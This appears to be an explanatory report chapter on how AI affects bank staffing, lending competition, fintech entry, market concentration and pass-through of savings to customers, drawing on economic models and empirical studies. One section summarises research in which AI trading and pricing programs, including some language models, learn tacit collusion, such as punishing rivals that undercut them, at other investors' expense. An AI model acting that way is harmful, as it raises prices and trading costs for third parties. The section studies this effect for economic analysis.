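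Like a call centre, a bank can shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. If 10% of Barclays' roughly 100,000 employees leave each year, the bank could cut 5,000 jobs a year by filling only half the vacancies. But some of those leaving will do work that AI can't, so the bank has to retrain some remaining staff and move them to other jobs. Vim Maru, who runs Barclays' British retail bank, seemed to expect something similar in April 2026, when he compared AI with cash machines and said that banks had redeployed staff after introducing the machines.

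Surveys about workforce reductions can miss hiring freezes. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that US banks have frozen hiring in some areas as they introduce AI. An executive whose bank has stopped recruiting junior analysts may truthfully say that nobody has lost a job to AI. The graduates the bank would otherwise have hired lose out, but they don't appear in its records.

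Moving work abroad can be mistaken for automation in a bank's accounts. Suppose a job costs $100,000 in London and $40,000 in another country. Moving it saves $60,000, as much as software that does 60% of the work at no cost, but the job still takes the same number of hours. If the bank hires an outside company to do the work, the bank's headcount also falls, so its revenue per employee rises even though nobody has become more productive. Closing a branch also removes jobs, but some of its customers travel further or phone the call centre instead.

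To separate these causes, a bank would have to publish how many employees and contractors it has in each country and function, and how much work each group handled. If a department processed the same number of loan applications in 20% fewer hours, counting contractors and staff abroad, and its error rate did not rise, automation would be a likely explanation. If hours fell by 20% in London and rose by the same number of hours in another country, the bank would have moved the work to cheaper labour.

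## Judging the effect on competition and prices

Even if all of Barclays' savings are real, its customers may not benefit. The money could go to shareholders as profit, to suppliers as software fees, to the remaining staff as pay, or to customers as cheaper loans and better deposit rates. Pass-through is the share of savings that reaches customers as lower prices. If software saves a lender $50 on each loan and the lender charges $20 less, pass-through is 40%. The other $30 goes to someone other than the borrower, but it is still an efficiency gain if the software saves resources.

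How much customers get depends largely on competition, and AI can change competition as well as costs.

### A street with two lenders

*Information Technology and Lender Competition* (Vives and Ye, 2024) models a street with a lender at each end and small businesses along it. Distance can be physical or a difference in expertise, so a bank that specialises in farms is far from a software company.

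Each lender quotes every business a rate, and the business chooses a lender. The lender then decides how much to lend and how closely to monitor the owner, who might use the money for her own benefit and let the project fail. Monitoring makes this less attractive, but it costs more the farther away the business is:

- monitoring cost = general cost × effort² ÷ (2 × (1 − distance penalty × distance))

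Distance runs from 0 (next door) to 1 (the far end of the street). With a distance penalty of 0.5, the same monitoring effort costs twice as much at the far end as next door. Faster computers and better data storage reduce the general cost of monitoring. Video calls reduce the distance penalty, and so does AI that helps a loan officer assess an unfamiliar industry. Machine learning on large data sets can reduce both.

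The nearer lender wins a business by matching the best offer its rival could make. If the general cost of monitoring borrowers falls equally for both lenders, the nearer one keeps the same relative advantage, so interest rates don't change, but both lend more and earn more. If the extra cost of monitoring more distant borrowers falls, the rival can make a better offer, and the nearer lender has to cut its rate.

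Lower rates help at first because an owner who keeps more of her project's profit has more reason to make it succeed. But the lender's margin also gives it a reason to monitor, so when the margin becomes very thin, the lender monitors less and offers smaller loans. Society's gain therefore rises and then falls as distance matters less.

The table applies Vives and Ye's formulas to invented figures to show the sizes involved. Suppose each $100 invested returns an average of $10 more than the lender's funding cost if the owner uses the money properly. Misusing it would be worth $20 to an unmonitored owner. The margin is what the lender expects to earn after funding costs and defaults but before monitoring costs. Lending and the total gain both start at 100.

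| | Margin per $100 lent | Total lending | Businesses' gain | Lenders' profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty of 0.5 | $6.18 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Same, with general cost 10% lower | $6.18 | 111 | 61 | 50 | 111 |
| Distance penalty of 0.2 | $4.90 | 102 | 75 | 36 | 111 |
| Distance penalty of 0.05 | $4.05 | 99 | 85 | 29 | 114 |
| No distance penalty | $3.33 | 92 | 89 | 22 | 111 |

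Cutting the general cost by 10% and cutting the distance penalty to 0.2 each raise the total gain by 11%, but lenders gain from the first and lose from the second. Businesses gain from the lower general cost because they can borrow more, even though their interest rates stay the same.

Removing the last of the distance penalty lowers the total gain by only about 3%. The drop is larger when owners are more tempted to misuse the money. If misuse were worth $45 per $100 to them, the total gain would peak at a penalty of about 0.15, then drop by about 7% as the penalty fell to zero. In both cases, businesses keep gaining and lenders bear the loss.

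The fall also depends on assuming that lenders cannot commit in advance to monitoring. A bank that wants to protect its reputation, or has to satisfy a supervisor, might keep monitoring even when its margin is thin. The rise therefore seems a safer prediction than the fall.

The model also predicts that a lender's closest customers pay the most. With a distance penalty of 0.5, a business next door to a lender pays a margin of $7.45, even though it costs less to monitor than one halfway along the street, which pays $3.33. Vives and Ye cite research in which banks did charge nearby borrowers more. They suggest that regulators could raise welfare by limiting such price differences. But to choose the right rate, a regulator would have to know how tempted borrowers are to misuse their loans.

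### AI and distant borrowers in the United States

The Census Bureau working paper *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, by Piao, Wang and Weng, tests part of this theory. It links banks' answers to a confidential technology survey with their small-business lending. The share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used more AI lent significantly more to distant borrowers, charged them lower interest rates and had fewer defaults among them.

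Ambitious banks might both adopt AI and expand into new areas, so Piao and colleagues used a bank's proximity to AI vendors as an instrumental variable. This assumes that a nearby vendor makes a bank more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect how far away it lends. But AI vendors may cluster in cities with skilled workers and fast-growing companies, where banks may lend over longer distances anyway. Vendors may also open offices near banks that already plan to buy AI.

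The best evidence against these objections is that Piao and colleagues found no similar effect for cloud systems, other software or hardware. If banks in technology hubs simply lent to more distant borrowers, the same pattern should appear for those technologies. But AI use could still reflect something else about a bank, such as unusually good data staff.

The increase in distant lending fits Vives and Ye's model, but the lower rates fit it less well. In the model, a lender can charge a given business more if it is the only one to improve its technology, because its advantage over its rival grows. Rates fall when distance matters less for every lender. The lower rates could be explained by better selection of borrowers. By the break-even formula in the risk pricing section, a fall in defaults from 4% to 2% lets a lender cut its rate by about two percentage points without reducing its margin.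 A lower rate on safer loans is therefore weak evidence that the bank shared its savings with borrowers.

Williams (2025) wrote in a banking trade magazine article, *How AI provides an edge in lending*, that AI may give banks a competitive edge. The comparison also measures an edge over other banks. If an AI-using bank wins a distant customer from a local one, its lending rises but total lending does not. The case for an increase in total lending is stronger in poorer areas and places with few banks, where Piao and colleagues found the largest effects, because borrowers there had fewer alternatives.

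Research on broadband is a closer test of what happens when technology improves for a whole market. Vives and Ye cite a study in which broadband's arrival increased competition between banks and lowered loan prices, as the model predicts when distance matters less. The Census data end in 2019, so they cover classical machine learning. Language models may make distance matter even less by helping loan officers learn about unfamiliar industries, but they could also cut general costs such as paperwork, which would leave loan rates unchanged.

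### When a fintech lender enters

Fintech lenders are technology companies that lend without a traditional branch network and usually without a banking licence. Vives and Ye (2024), in *Fintech Entry, Lending Market Competition, and Welfare*, show that flexible pricing can be enough for these lenders to win customers, even if their costs are no lower than a bank's.

Suppose a bank lends $100,000 to each of 1,000 businesses at 9% and earns $3,000 a year on each loan. A fintech offers 100 of them 8.5%. If the bank must charge everyone the same rate, matching the offer cuts its profit to $2,500 a loan, or $2.5 million in total. It earns more by letting the 100 businesses leave and making $2.7 million on the other 900. The fintech wins those customers even if it has the same costs as the bank and is somewhat worse at monitoring.

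A fintech can also affect prices without making any loans, so its market share is a poor measure of the competition it creates. *FinTech Competition in Lending* (Vives, 2025) describes three cases. Banks ignore an inefficient fintech because it poses no threat. If the fintech is somewhat more efficient, they cut their rates to keep it out, so borrowers gain although its market share is zero. It starts to lend only when it improves further, and then mostly to businesses far from any bank.

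Entry can also leave some borrowers worse off. As banks cut their single rate, they may stop serving distant businesses that are no longer profitable. A fintech can then raise its rates for those businesses, unless other fintechs compete with it. If banks, like fintechs, can set individual rates, they can still compete everywhere, and in the model fintech entry always helps borrowers. AI pricing tools might therefore make banks stronger competitors, even though the same tools can help a lender with market power charge more.

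Better screening can also make it harder for good borrowers to get credit. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* (Chu and Wei, 2024) shows that this can happen in a model with two banks and one fintech, when the fintech judges applicants more accurately than the banks do. One reason may be that a bank worries about attracting applicants the fintech has turned down, and so becomes more cautious with everyone.

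Studies have reached different conclusions on whether fintech loans default more often than bank loans, and Vives offers an explanation. A fintech that wins customers through low, targeted rates has a thin margin and little reason to monitor borrowers, so a larger share of its loans default. A fintech that pays much more for its funds than banks do has to charge higher rates, serves fewer businesses and monitors them more closely, so a smaller share default. A difference in default rates may therefore reflect funding costs more than the quality of the lenders' algorithms.

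### Why non-bank lenders grew

Technology explains only part of the growth of non-bank lenders. Vives reports that Buchak and co-authors estimated that technology accounted for about 35% of the growth of non-bank mortgage lenders in the United States between 2008 and 2015, and heavier regulation of banks for about 55%.

A lender that avoids a capital requirement has lower costs, but it doesn't use fewer staff or computers to make a loan. If the requirement protected taxpayers or other banks from losses, avoiding it may partly shift risk to them. On these estimates, attributing all the growth in market share to better technology would overstate the efficiency gain almost threefold.

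The share of small and medium-sized firms seeking finance that applied to a fintech or online lender hasn't grown steadily. Vives reports that it rose from 19% in 2016 to almost a third in 2019, then fell to 23% in the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey. Banks still reported more competition for small-business loans from fintechs and credit unions than in an earlier survey, and about as much as before from other banks, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The journal suggested that tax and regulatory advantages may be the main reasons, which would make technology a lesser cause.

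### Will AI favour the largest firms?

Fixed costs favour large firms. If a credit model costs $5 million a year to build and maintain, that is 0.01% of lending for a bank with $50 billion of loans but 1% for a bank with $500 million, which could take up a large part of the smaller bank's margin. The big US banks in the D.A. Davidson survey also expected larger percentage savings from AI than the average bank did.

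Small firms can rent a model instead. If a supplier charges 0.05% of loans, the small bank pays $250,000 a year and avoids the $5 million. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms already ran internal workflows on a foundation model from an outside supplier. But renting gives a bank no lasting advantage over rivals who rent the same model, and it makes the bank dependent on the supplier. If only two or three suppliers offer good models and switching is expensive, they could raise their prices and keep much of the saving, leaving little for customers even if many lenders compete.

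Data can favour either a specialised bank, which knows its borrowers personally, or an outside lender that has only data. *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) compares the two, using farm loans as an example. Loan officers once had to visit a farm to judge its crop rotation and the state of its barns, but any lender can now see some of this in satellite images. Such broader data help the outside lender most because it learns some of what only the specialised bank used to know.

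More precise versions of the data that lenders already have often strengthen the specialist instead. When both lenders read the same records more accurately, they agree more often about who is a good risk and bid for the same borrowers. The specialist also has private information, so the outsider tends to win a borrower when that information is unfavourable. He and colleagues found a similar effect when the two lenders' data-based judgements became more correlated. If small lenders all rent one scoring model, they may save money but become weaker competitors to a bank with private knowledge.

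Open banking policies let customers share their bank records with other companies, and are meant to broaden access to data. According to Vives, *Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) found that open banking made small businesses more likely to start borrowing from non-bank lenders and reduced their interest costs. It did not necessarily reach businesses that had been unable to borrow at all, although Vives cites more positive results from India and Germany. It also carries the risk that a fintech that already has better software than any bank could become dominant once it has the banks' data too.

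Competition can also lead lenders to spend too much on technology. In Vives's framework, when such technology is cheap, each lender invests in reaching distant customers, hoping to take them from rivals. Once all have invested, they are more alike, compete harder and earn less, and society can also lose if monitoring suffers. Lenders would then have a reason to merge, so technology that first increases competition may later reduce the number of competitors.

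The studies described earlier disagree on whether AI helps large or small funds more. Large, older hedge funds gained most from generative AI, but among mutual funds that followed machine-learning signals, smaller ones gained more. One possible reason is that large hedge funds can pay for specialists and private data, while a small mutual fund can trade on a signal without moving the price much. The AI-driven hedge funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, so they have not concentrated the industry so far.

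### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Prices can stay high even with several competitors if the competitors learn not to compete hard. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders know what an asset is really worth. Each can profit by buying when the price is too low, but large orders push the price up and shrink everyone's profit. The traders would earn most as a group if each ordered less than it would under competition. In a simple version with two traders, a cartel would trade about 25% less than competitors and earn 12.5% more, according to Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*

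Dou and colleagues gave the traders Q-learning programs. Such a program keeps a running score for each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest score, and sometimes tries another. The programs did not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, yet they earned more than competitive profits in two ways.

When random trading by others was low and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish suspected overtrading. If the price moved far from its usual level, a sign that one of them might have traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit and so made overtrading unattractive.

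In other markets the programs traded cautiously because they had learned badly. Suppose a large order earns $10 on average and a small one $8, but random trading can raise or lower the large order's result by $30 and the small one's by only $5. After an unlucky $20 loss, a program may stop placing large orders and never learn that they earn more on average. The program corrects for a lucky $40 gain because it keeps placing large orders until their average result returns to normal. When every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more at other investors' expense. Prices also reflect less information, and trading costs everyone else more.

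The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair point about the word, and it matters in competition law, which mainly targets agreements between people. But the investors on the other side lose the same amount of money whether or not there was an agreement.

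The cause matters more for how long the extra profit can last. Tran and Yu tested the cause by copying a simulated market, forcing one trader to deviate from its strategy for a single period in one copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two copies. In their main trading test, Q-learning programs reduced their trading 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and earned 46% of the extra profit that a cartel would make. Yet the rival did not react to the deviation, so it was not enforcing the lower level of trading, and the trader that deviated gained 23% of a normal period's profit. The bias towards trading less disappeared when the programs also updated their scores for orders they had not placed.

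This market resembled those in which Dou and colleagues expected bad learning, so the two studies agree on that point, but they differ over what should happen next. Dou and colleagues argue that traders will stick with simple programs because if one upgraded, the others would follow and the extra profit would disappear. But a fund that can earn more this month with better software has a strong reason to buy it, whatever its rivals do later. Profits should therefore be less durable when they depend on a shared mistake than when they depend on punishment.

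Programs that set prices for goods do learn to punish rivals for undercutting them. In Tran and Yu's pricing test, Q-learning sellers answered a rival's price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and undercutting lost money. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more advanced learning method and found that punishment made undercutting unprofitable in 36% of simulations. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is 137 years if a lender changes its rates once a day but about 14 hours for a program that acts every second. Unless lenders train their pricing programs in simulations first, the danger of collusion is greater in trading than in loan pricing.

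Language models behave differently again. Of nine that Tran and Yu tested on pricing using only written instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival that undercut it. Others charged high prices for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as anchoring on a number in the prompt. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. After further training against a rival that kept undercutting it, a small model learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine runs this made a 10% price cut unprofitable. All these results come from simplified markets with few participants, so they show what such programs can learn but don't measure how much investors or borrowers lose today.

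### When everyone uses the same model

Competing firms can also behave alike without gaining anything from it. Suppose 100 funds each misjudge a company's value by about 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the average estimate is off by only about 1%. If they all rely on one model and make the same mistake, the average is off by 10%, and the funds may all want to sell at once when they discover the mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this argument about trading agents that share training data or an underlying model, and adds that a market that can cope with random mistakes may not cope with correlated ones.

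If each of three lenders wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the lenders all use the same model on the same data, the figure is 20%. Applicants then have little more choice than they would with one lender.

Dou and colleagues gave every simulated trader the same algorithm and settings. They say this similarity contributes to both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They also warn that shared foundation models could make real traders similar without any of them planning it.

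It is less clear how much shared models have made real portfolios alike. Firms can give the same model different data, instructions and risk limits, and human analysts who read the same news also make similar mistakes. Researchers could measure how much two funds' portfolios overlap before and after both adopt the same supplier's model, then compare the change with that in pairs of funds that use different suppliers. They would also need to check whether the funds sold the same assets in a crisis, since similar holdings do the most damage when their owners all sell at once.

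### What reaches borrowers, savers and fund investors

The evidence suggests that competition affects **loan rates** more than cost savings do. The broadband and open-banking studies found lower borrowing costs when borrowers could more easily turn to another lender, but the auto lender in the randomised experiment made better decisions and charged slightly higher rates. Some borrowers also pay extra for speed. Vives cites research, including Buchak and co-authors' work on US mortgages, in which fintech lenders charged more than banks because customers valued their convenience. Those customers may still be better off, even though a comparison of rates would suggest that lower costs had led to higher rates.

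None of these studies measured both a lender's cost savings and the change in its prices, so they can't show what share of the savings reached borrowers. Bazot's comparison of countries, described earlier, covers whole financial sectors and suggests that those in the United States, Britain and Canada kept most of their productivity gains up to 2015.

**Deposit rates** can rise even at banks that save nothing from automation. In *How Disruptive is Financial Technology?*, Cumming, Farag and colleagues (2026) studied Lending Club and Prosper, two US platforms where investors fund other people's loans. Some states barred the platforms from raising money from residents, then lifted the restrictions at different times. Using data from 2004 to 2019, they compared small banks' branches in states that had lifted the restrictions with the same banks' branches in states that had not. Deposit costs rose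 by about 5.9% where the platforms could compete for savers' money.

That is a relative increase, so a deposit rate of 1% would become about 1.06%, or an extra $5.90 a year on $10,000. The banks did not lose deposits. Large banks showed no such rise, and neither did small banks in neighbouring states, which makes a regional boom an unlikely explanation. But comparing a bank's branches across states excludes the many small banks with branches only in their home state.

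The extra interest is mostly a transfer from banks to savers, and banks may recover part of it from borrowers. It came from a new rival's demand for money rather than from lower bank costs. A bank that cuts its costs with AI has no similar reason to pay savers more unless it wants more deposits.

Fund fees are the weakest evidence of AI's effect on prices. If AI cuts the research costs of a $1 billion fund by $1 million a year, passing on the full saving would lower a 0.5% fee to 0.4%. But the manager keeps the whole saving until competition or clients force a change. Typical fees on active share funds fell by more than half between 1980 and 2007, before generative AI existed. Cheap index funds also gave investors an alternative that needed no analysts. A further decline now would not by itself show that managers were passing on savings from AI.

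Robo-advisers charge less than most human advisers, but clients who used to invest on their own, like Vanguard's, can pay more. To measure how much of AI's cost savings funds pass on to investors, researchers would have to track fees and after-fee returns at funds that adopted AI at different dates and compare them with those at similar funds that had not yet adopted it.
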